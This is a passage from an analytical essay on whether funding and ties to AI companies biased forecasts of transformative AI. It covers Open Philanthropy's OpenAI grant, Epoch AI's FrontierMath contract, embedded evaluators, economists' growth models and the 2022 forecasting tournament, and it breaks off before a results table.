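Open Philanthropy funded forecasts that ranged from an economic explosion in the 2040s to a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. This range rules out a policy of publishing only early or only late dates, but the funding could still have had a smaller effect. A 27% difference like the one Lundh's team measured would be impossible to detect in a dozen reports, especially when they forecast different things and several authors worked in the same office.

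No one has compared funded forecasters with similar unfunded ones under controlled conditions. A simple comparison of the two groups would prove little, because the funder may have chosen people who already held certain views or who knew more. The best available test would compare applicants who barely received a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be alike in most other ways. If everyone stated a median date when they applied and again a few years later, the test could separate selection from any later effect of the money.

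Coefficient Giving could run this test on its future applicants, as long as the staff who choose the grantees never see the dates. The test would need many more applicants than the handful of people who build timeline models, and it would miss anyone who never applied because they thought the question was silly.

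## Whether ties to AI companies moved independent forecasters

A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* listed the most prominent forecasts of powerful AI by about 2027 as those from the AI company Anthropic, *AI 2027*, and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Former OpenAI employees led all three. Many forecasters who never worked for an AI company have friends or clients at one. These ties can give forecasters real information but also a reason to be biased, so their early dates are hard to interpret.

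### Open Philanthropy's partnership with OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work the money funded. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, planned to visit about once a week, and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with another director. Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, partly to improve its understanding of AI research.

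Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates for such a partnership, so OpenAI's own employees may have helped recommend OpenAI. That August, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures with its grants and removed most of the old ones, so outsiders know more about this tie than about later ones.

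The grant probably mattered less to OpenAI than its size suggests. A participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reread messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely just have had to raise more money sooner.

The personal ties continued after the grant ended. The Amodeis left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined the company in early 2025.

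There is little sign that closeness to OpenAI led Open Philanthropy to expect AI sooner. In 2016, before Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, Karnofsky put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 10% or more. In 2021 he gave the same minimum, with a median of 2060. He already knew Amodei and Christiano in 2016, so they could have influenced his first estimate, but four years on OpenAI's board don't seem to have changed it. By December 2025, when he worked at Anthropic, he thought TAI more likely than not by about 2031. But ChatGPT and its successors had appeared in the meantime, and people with no stake in Anthropic had moved their dates too.

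### Forecasters who left the companies

Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI to arrive soon before he worked for an AI company. He published his argument about twelve more orders of magnitude of compute in 2021 and joined OpenAI the next year. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him stock that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the stock. He held his view before he owned the stock and didn't change it when he thought he had lost it, so money is a poor explanation for the view. He does have a reputation to protect, since he is now best known for expecting AI soon.

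OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and after publishing *Situational Awareness* he founded an investment fund that bets on AI. The fund can profit if other investors come to share his forecast, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. That is a reason to be wary of the forecast, but the fund is also evidence that he believes it, since someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would want to invest in AI.

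Other forecasters with a commercial interest in AI have given late dates. In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents. Erdil had just argued that full automation of remote work was about two decades away. In December 2025 Barnett still expected the growth explosion in Cotra's definition of TAI in about 2045. Long timelines would not obviously help promote a company that wants to automate work.

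### Epoch AI's clients and the FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI lists work for four leading AI companies, though it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000:

| Company | Work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | FrontierMath benchmark (2024–25); an audit of its data and a verifier for a set of open problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024–25); model evaluations (2025); tests of an AI "co-mathematician" (2026) |
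| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |

The list gives no prices, but Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants. It also keeps part of its savings in AI and semiconductor stocks so that it will have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is sensible financial planning, but it also means Epoch gets richer if investors expect AI to do well.

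The FrontierMath contract caused the most trouble. Epoch wanted to build a set of mathematics problems hard enough to test the best AI models. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, Epoch then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the problems and could see all the questions and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside as an independent test.

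More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for the benchmark, and many didn't know about OpenAI's role. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most thought only Epoch would use their work. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying, but Epoch didn't do so consistently. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, and asked for that permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024. The first version of Epoch's paper didn't mention OpenAI.

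On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support the same day, but did not explain who owned the problems and who could see them until January 2025, after a public complaint. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept its word, it could have used the problems to compare versions of a model during development, which would tend to raise the final score.

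Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish this information. It also began contacting past contributors individually to address their questions and concerns.

Nothing here suggests that Epoch changed a timeline to please OpenAI, and Erdil was forecasting long timelines in the same period, which is evidence against it. The contract could still distort forecasts indirectly. Many people treat a jump in a benchmark score as evidence that AI is getting closer, and if one company has seen the questions, the jump may exaggerate its progress. The contract also shows that a client can delay disclosure without asking anyone to say anything false.

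### Three reasons to expect AI sooner

People close to AI companies might expect AI sooner because they see unreleased models and may learn that a method works months before anyone else does. They might also favor early dates because they own stock or because their colleagues would think less of them for doubting the company's mission. Or the companies might mostly attract and hire people who already expected AI soon.

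These explanations make different predictions about the same person over time:

| Explanation | Before joining | While at the company | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | Like other researchers | Earlier dates and more accurate short-range forecasts | Advantage fades as the information ages |
| Financial or social interest | Like other researchers | Earlier dates but no gain in accuracy | Later dates, once the stock and the colleagues are gone |
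| Selective hiring | Already early | Little change | Little change |

Kokotajlo's history fits selective hiring best, but he is one unusual person. Surveys cover many more people but usually collect each group's answers only once. They can therefore show whether company staff expect AI sooner than other people do, but not when they formed that view.

### What the surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers among the panel's 339 experts. The differences between these groups were small and rarely statistically significant. This result counts somewhat against all three explanations, which predict that industry staff will give earlier dates.

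The large gap was between the panel and the heads of the leading AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. On average, the experts expected only 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", the scenario closest to those predictions. Chief executives have the most to gain when investors believe human-level AI will come soon. But they may also know more than their staff, and people who found a company to build AGI are more strongly self-selected for believing in it than people who apply to work there. The gap alone doesn't show which of these explanations applies, or that the panel was right.

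Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked similar questions between October 2025 and February 2026. In their rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They usually combined 27 people from AI companies with 25 policy researchers:

| Group | People | Chance of the rapid scenario (middle half of answers) | Median forecast of annual US growth in the late 2040s if it happens |
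|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 52 | 5–20% | 5.3% |
| Economists | 69 | 7–20% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 5–15% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 5–25% | 4.5% |

The group that included company staff was no more confident of rapid AI progress than the economists were, but the two groups disagreed about what such AI would do to the economy. Inside information should help most with predicting AI progress, because seeing an unreleased model can teach forecasters a lot about next year's AI but very little about economic growth in 2048. It is therefore a poor explanation for this pattern. A shared enthusiasm for AI would explain it better, but so would the economists' knowledge of how slowly past inventions raised growth.

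Both surveys are weak evidence about employees of the leading AI companies. Karger and colleagues also recruited from start-ups and from companies that only apply other people's models. Their survey took eight hours on average, and the employees most convinced that AGI is two years away may have declined to spend that time on it. Combining company employees with policy researchers could also hide a difference between the two groups.

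LEAP's spring 2026 survey shows that people can move towards earlier dates without working for an AI company. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did over nine months. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts' median. Among those who assumed AGI would come this century, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The institute didn't break these answers down by employer.

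### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, would get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

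A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the limits on their work. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had re-run Cotra's model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a visit of only six weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise.

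Forecasters have already used this access. In November, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, and its biggest reason was METR's October assessment of Anthropic. The change is consistent with forecasters responding to better information, since METR has no stock to sell and takes no money from AI companies.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. By that standard, Karnofsky's household in 2017 would have disqualified Open Philanthropy from judging OpenAI. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, which gives METR a reason to stay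 on good terms with the company.

It isn't obvious which way a tie to an AI company would push a forecaster's timeline. A company raising money may like to hear that its models are speeding up research, while one facing regulation may prefer to hear that they aren't. Paying the evaluator would add a more familiar problem, a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for a similar service, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

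For an earlier review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that drew on this private evidence, so that readers could tell which ones they were unable to check. The facts Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish include its compute and training details, which a forecaster would most like to put into a timeline model.

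## What researchers outside these circles concluded

Forecasters with no ties to Open Philanthropy, Epoch AI or an AI company would be a useful check on those who have such ties. Economists are the best candidates, since some of them were modelling runaway growth before Cotra wrote her report. They study how AI would affect economic output, which Cotra also used to define TAI, and rarely predict when AI will reach a given level of ability. But several of these economists have closer links to the forecasters than one might expect.

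### Robin Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described the history of the world economy as a sequence of "growth modes", each with its own steady growth rate. In the current mode, the economy doubles about every 15 years. He thought a faster mode might begin by about 2048, in which each doubling would take between a month and four years. At the slow end of that range, the economy would grow by about 19% a year, close to the 20% to 30% in Cotra's definition of TAI.

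In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson fitted a series of exponential growth modes to estimates of world output going back two million years and found three: hunting, farming and industry. The two transitions between them are very little evidence for the timing of a third.

Hanson's date of about 2048 is close to Cotra's 2052, but it isn't independent support for it, because Hanson is better described as one of the network's teachers than as an outsider. He announced the idea on a transhumanist mailing list, and Bostrom thanked him in a paper the same year. His work also influenced David Roodman's growth report for Open Philanthropy. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky called Hanson's work the main attempt he knew of to explore whether a faster growth mode might follow.

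### Why slow tasks hold back growth

Economists outside the network mostly worry about bottlenecks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) treated AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation and combined this view with the economist William Baumol's idea of "cost disease". As farming and manufacturing became more productive, their share of GDP often shrank, while the share of slowly improving services grew. Growth therefore depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". It could explode if AI did every task in both production and research, but if some essential tasks stayed slow to improve, they could keep it modest.

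How much the slow tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another. When σ is zero, tasks are like ingredients in a fixed recipe, where extra flour can't replace missing eggs. Doing enough of some tasks can make up for doing very little of the others if σ is 1 or more.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a simple formula for an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. If σ is below 1, output is multiplied by:

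gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to all cognitive work, which they take to be about a third of GDP. The table uses the same assumption throughout and changes only σ. The last column spreads the gain evenly over ten years.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Output multiplied by | Extra growth per year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's choice) | 1.19 | 1.8% |
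| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.1% |
| 0.67 (Davidson's best guess) | 2.25 | 8.4% |
| 0.9 | 38 | 44% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | Infinite |

With a σ of 0.3, infinitely good AI would roughly double the US economic growth rate for a decade. With a σ of 0.9, growth would be well above 30% a year, the level Davidson called explosive.

Davidson's value for σ follows from the ρ of −0.5 in his takeoff model, since σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Like Jones and Tonetti, he expected slow tasks to hold back fast ones, but less strongly. The difference between their predictions grows as AI takes over more of the economy. If AI did 95% of all work infinitely well, output would rise 3.6-fold with Jones and Tonetti's σ and 400-fold with Davidson's.

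The formula probably understates the gain because it counts displaced workers as idle. In practice, many of them would move to the remaining tasks and ease the bottleneck.

Computers are the best historical argument for a low σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones, who co-wrote both papers, as saying that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. Vast improvement in one kind of work can therefore leave overall growth almost unchanged, but this example doesn't establish how many bottlenecks would remain if AI could also decide what to compute and act on the answer.

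### William Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, looked for signs that the economy was already approaching a "singularity", a point after which computing and AI make growth speed up sharply. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he concluded that the key question was how well information could substitute for conventional inputs.

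Hanson describes one of his simulations in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias. In it, the amount of labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because σ is above 1, businesses spend a growing share of their money on capital as it improves. Growth therefore accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

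Nordhaus tested six predictions about how economic statistics should already be moving if the economy were on this path, and the best estimates for four of them had the wrong sign. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* explains that productivity growth, for example, should have been accelerating but was slowing down. Its author took the results to mean that there would be no singularity before 2100.

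Another sign would be a rise in capital's share of income towards 100%. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for American business, this share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace, it would take about another 150 years to reach 100%.

These tests are good evidence against claims made in 2015 that the explosion had already begun. They are less useful for ruling out a later explosion, because they rely on it building up gradually and showing in national statistics long in advance. Capital's share of income is also a poor warning sign if σ is below 1. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, growth accelerates while that share stays near its current level. The tests also predate ChatGPT, since Nordhaus published his final version in 2021.

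### Daron Acemoglu's estimate

The lowest well-known estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and another Nobel laureate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the amount the economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital, over ten years. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the effect of small improvements on the whole economy depends on the size of each saving and the share of the economy it applies to:

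productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu's column *Don’t Believe the AI Hype* gives the inputs to his estimate. Experiments with AI in writing and customer service suggested that it cut labour costs by 27%. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the total saving was 14.4%. He estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks within the decade. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives 0.0066, or a gain of 0.66% over ten years.

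Acemoglu's estimate is low almost entirely because of his inputs. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same formula would give a gain of 25%, though Hulten's theorem becomes less reliable for changes that large. In 2024, Philippe Aghion, a co-author of the 2019 chapter, and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and, according to Jones and Tonetti, estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points *per year*, about ten times as much as he did. Estimates from outside the forecasting network can therefore differ as widely as those from inside it.

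The formula also counts only the savings from doing tasks more cheaply. If AI speeds up invention, as Davidson's model assumes, the gains could keep growing after the first round of savings. Ten years may be too short for much of that to happen, but because the formula leaves it out, Acemoglu's estimate provides little evidence about the 2040s or 2050s, the decades on which Cotra's forecast centered.

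Acemoglu had strong views about AI before he made the 4.6% estimate. *How AI Fails Us* (2021), which he wrote with Siddarth and colleagues, called the goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people "both unproductive and dangerous". In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), he wrote that doctors needed much more reliable AI, not "gimmicks" such as language models that can write Shakespearean sonnets. Anyone who suspects that Cotra chose inputs to fit her beliefs has similar reason to ask whether Acemoglu did the same.

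The 2021 paper had ties too. Three of its seven authors had positions at Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor. Its acknowledgments also thank Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, and Allan Dafoe, who had founded an AI governance group at the Future of Humanity Institute. Acemoglu wasn't a neutral judge, though that doesn't make the productivity estimate wrong.

### Newer growth models

Jones and Tonetti's paper is the most detailed attempt so far to base a forecast on the history of automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call a "heroic measurement". By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculated that machines had improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs, so most of the benefit of automation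 came from moving tasks to machines that kept improving. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

They then simulated the future. As in Davidson's model, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. They ran two main versions:

- **Machines improve as they have in business generally.** Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
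- **Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.** Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The second version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. The paper is a draft, and its title page warns that "the numbers may change". The results also depend on the chatbot's answers. Halving the measured rate of automation cuts the estimated advantage of machines in business from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

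Still, the date in the second version is close to the median of biological anchors, even though Jones and Tonetti never estimate how much compute AI needs. In talk slides titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly!" But in the paper of the same name, Jones (2026) warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits and speed up its dangers, since damaging one link can break the whole chain.

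Bayesian Investor, a critic, heard Jones speak at Manifest, a forecasting festival popular with rationalists. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040 but expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Both accept the feedback loop, so they disagree mostly about how quickly the remaining tasks will be automated.

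Other recent papers disagree about whether bottlenecks are decisive. *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a 2026 paper on AI and innovation, contrasts Jones's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that bottlenecks can even encourage automation. When tasks can't easily replace one another, those with little data become scarce and valuable, so capital flows to them and generates the missing data. But if tasks are easy to substitute, capital may keep flowing to those that machines already do well, and automation could in principle stop there.

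There is also an objection to the explosive models that has nothing to do with σ. As Davidson noted in his growth report, standard models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies that this result balances on a knife edge. If AI replaces all workers, output depends only on capital, which the economy can keep accumulating:

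output = A × capital^α

If α is even slightly below 1, each addition to capital yields less than the last and growth eventually slows, while if α is above 1, growth accelerates towards infinity. Nobody has measured α for an economy without workers. But a slowdown that began only after output had grown a thousandfold would still allow a transformation, so the objection is a stronger argument against infinite growth than against TAI.

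The people who built these models are professionally connected. Jones and Tonetti thank Philip Trammell, who also reviewed Davidson's growth report, and they presented their paper at METR. They cite Davidson, Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI. Davidson has written a paper with Anton Korinek, another of his reviewers, and Basil Halperin, who won an Open Philanthropy prize for arguing that TAI was probably not close. These contacts make the economists less independent, but Jones and Tonetti's scepticism is more informative because they knew the case for rapid growth when they rejected it.

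### AI as normal technology

The best-known challenge from computer science comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and getting people and businesses to adopt them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so a breakthrough in methods may take many years to be turned into products and adopted.

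"AI as Normal Technology" rejects fast takeoff and describes its view as the median outcome, but it doesn't attach probabilities to that view, which makes it hard to compare with Cotra's forecast or to score later. The essay says openly that it states a worldview instead of defending a proposition.

Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) place themselves on a chart whose axes are how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to that change. They criticise AI executives for ignoring the obstacles and defenders of the status quo for treating them as permanent. In medicine, for instance, clinical trials might delay new drugs however quickly AI discovers them, but regulators could change how trials work.

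This position is closer to the timeline modelers' than the phrase "normal technology" suggests. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They disagree with most forecasts over the evidence, because they think AI is improving much faster on tasks whose answers are easy to check than on open-ended ones.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days to answer two questions from machine-learning papers that were not yet public. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but researchers who had worked on the original papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Two results are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had produced them.

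Unlike Cotra, the group recorded what people expected before they saw the results. Twelve collaborators gave a median chance of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the failure was not very surprising. But these mostly sceptical researchers underestimated AI at engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about errors expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and the agents got past all but one.

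Kapoor and Narayanan have financial ties to the network too. Open Philanthropy helped fund their group's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a system for testing AI agents, and OpenAI gave the group free use of its models. They also have a reputation to protect, and their new organisation has more to offer donors if obstacles to AI turn out to matter.

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi are more hostile to the idea of a singularity. They trace it to 1990s science fiction and call its continued influence on debate a "scandal". The idea could still be true even if it came from fiction.

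### Government scenarios

Governments and international organisations have mostly declined to give a date. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The scenarios range from stalled to accelerated progress, and the OECD considers all four plausible.

Britain's Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios in 2026. They range from a slowdown with less disruption than expected to a takeoff with large economic effects, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* calls them tools for testing policy and "not predictions", but says AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030.

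A set of scenarios this wide can hardly be wrong, so it gives no independent estimate of when TAI will arrive. It shows that officials with no need to please Open Philanthropy consider very rapid progress possible enough to plan for. But they probably didn't reach that view alone, since the British office worked with the government's AI Security Institute and drew on industry experts, some of whom may have read the same forecasts as everyone else.

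### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the apparent conflict comes from definitions. The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate coding around the end of 2027 or a few years later, while Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation puts growth at 2.5% in 2075. Both could be right, because software is only about 2% of GDP. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, infinitely productive programmers would raise output by 2% if σ is 0.5, and by about 1% if it is 0.3. The forecasts conflict only if automated programmers soon produce AI that can do nearly everything else.

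Data could settle part of the remaining disagreement, but the two sides use different data. Compute-based models extrapolate from very fast trends in chips, spending and algorithms, while economists extrapolate from slow trends in productivity and past automation. Neither set of data includes a machine that can do most human work. Estimates of σ are also indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 study that found a value of 0.4 to 0.5, but it measured substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks.

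Where the evidence is inconclusive, researchers rely on their priors. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the divide to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously constrain growth. A century and a half of steady American growth supports that belief, and a growth economist who predicts 30% a year risks looking foolish. Economists therefore have reasons to choose a low σ, just as forecasters in Berkeley have reasons to choose a low compute requirement.

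Spending on AI may eventually give some evidence about σ. If σ is low, AI's share of GDP should stop rising as its work becomes cheap and plentiful, and more spending should go to the tasks it can't do. Computers have roughly followed this pattern. In Jones's figures, information technology has stayed below about 4.5% of the economy despite enormous improvements. But AI's share would rise while businesses are still adopting it, whatever the value of σ.

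## Which forecasters have been more accurate

If a prior belief that transformative AI will arrive early distorts people's judgement, those who hold it should predict rapid progress that doesn't happen, and people without it should forecast more accurately. Nobody can check this yet for the arrival of transformative AI itself, but forecasters have also made many shorter-range predictions about benchmark scores and revenue, some of which can now be compared with what happened.

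### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022. According to Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's posts on the results, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses these numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered one of the questions on AI risk, so there must have been more than 80.

The experts worked on AI, climate change, biological threats or nuclear war. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director calls the experts "in many ways a convenience sample". The institute had approached university labs, companies and think tanks, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert.

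About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the full report as quoted by a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts therefore had much closer ties to the communities that built the timeline models. This makes the tournament a test of whether those communities' beliefs made forecasts less accurate, though only a rough one, because most of the experts had never attended such a meetup. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

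There were four stages, and Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes most of them. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in teams that combined the two. In the last stage, they could revise their forecasts again after reading another team's summary. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the whole process.

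The questions ranged from AI benchmark scores in 2024 to human extinction by 2100. For short-range questions, the institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. A well-known example is the Brier score:

penalty = (p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event is 30% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if they say 30%, but 0.25 if they say 10% or 50%. Overstating or understating the probability therefore raises their expected penalty.

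Because a bonus paid in 2100 would not motivate participants, the institute rewarded them on questions about the distant future for predicting what superforecasters and experts would answer. It had some evidence that this works from an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public. On short-range questions, people who had to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people who were paid for being right, and both groups did better than a group with no incentive. But the method rewards people for predicting opinion, so if superforecasters expect AI too late, participants will earn the most by repeating that mistake.

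The institute also offered prizes for persuasive written arguments, but few people changed their minds. Some participants later blamed the format. One doubted that comment threads could handle such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Another recalled a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames.

### When they expected advanced AI

Forecasters in the tournament predicted when a single AI system would first meet four conditions: reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify the AI, answer questions well in many expert fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Meeting these conditions is much easier than transforming the economy. Forecasters also predicted whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed by a given year.

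| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that year | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Number who gave a year for advanced AI | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Number who answered the Bostrom question | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

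Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the question about Bostrom, so one unusual answer can make a big difference. Discussion reduced the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI by 38%, while the AI experts' dates spread out by 35%.

A survey after the tournament had more respondents, but their answers were inconsistent. The survey defined TAI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, and 23 AI experts gave a median 15% chance of that happening by 2070. The same number of AI experts gave a median of only 5% for growth that fast by 2100. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070, so at least some of them contradicted themselves. The superforecasters made the same mistake to a smaller degree, giving 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. Neither group seems to have had a settled opinion about such distant events.

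Other people with good forecasting records expected advanced AI much sooner. When the tournament closed, forecasts on Metaculus implied that it would arrive between 2028 and 2040. Samotsvety, the forecasting group Nuño Sempere belonged to, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050, though this was in January 2023, after ChatGPT had come out. Skilled forecasters therefore don't all expect AI to arrive late. The superforecasters also had some exposure to the timeline modelers' work, since tournament teams cited Cotra's report and Karnofsky's forecasts among the arguments for earlier dates.

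### How the tournament forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

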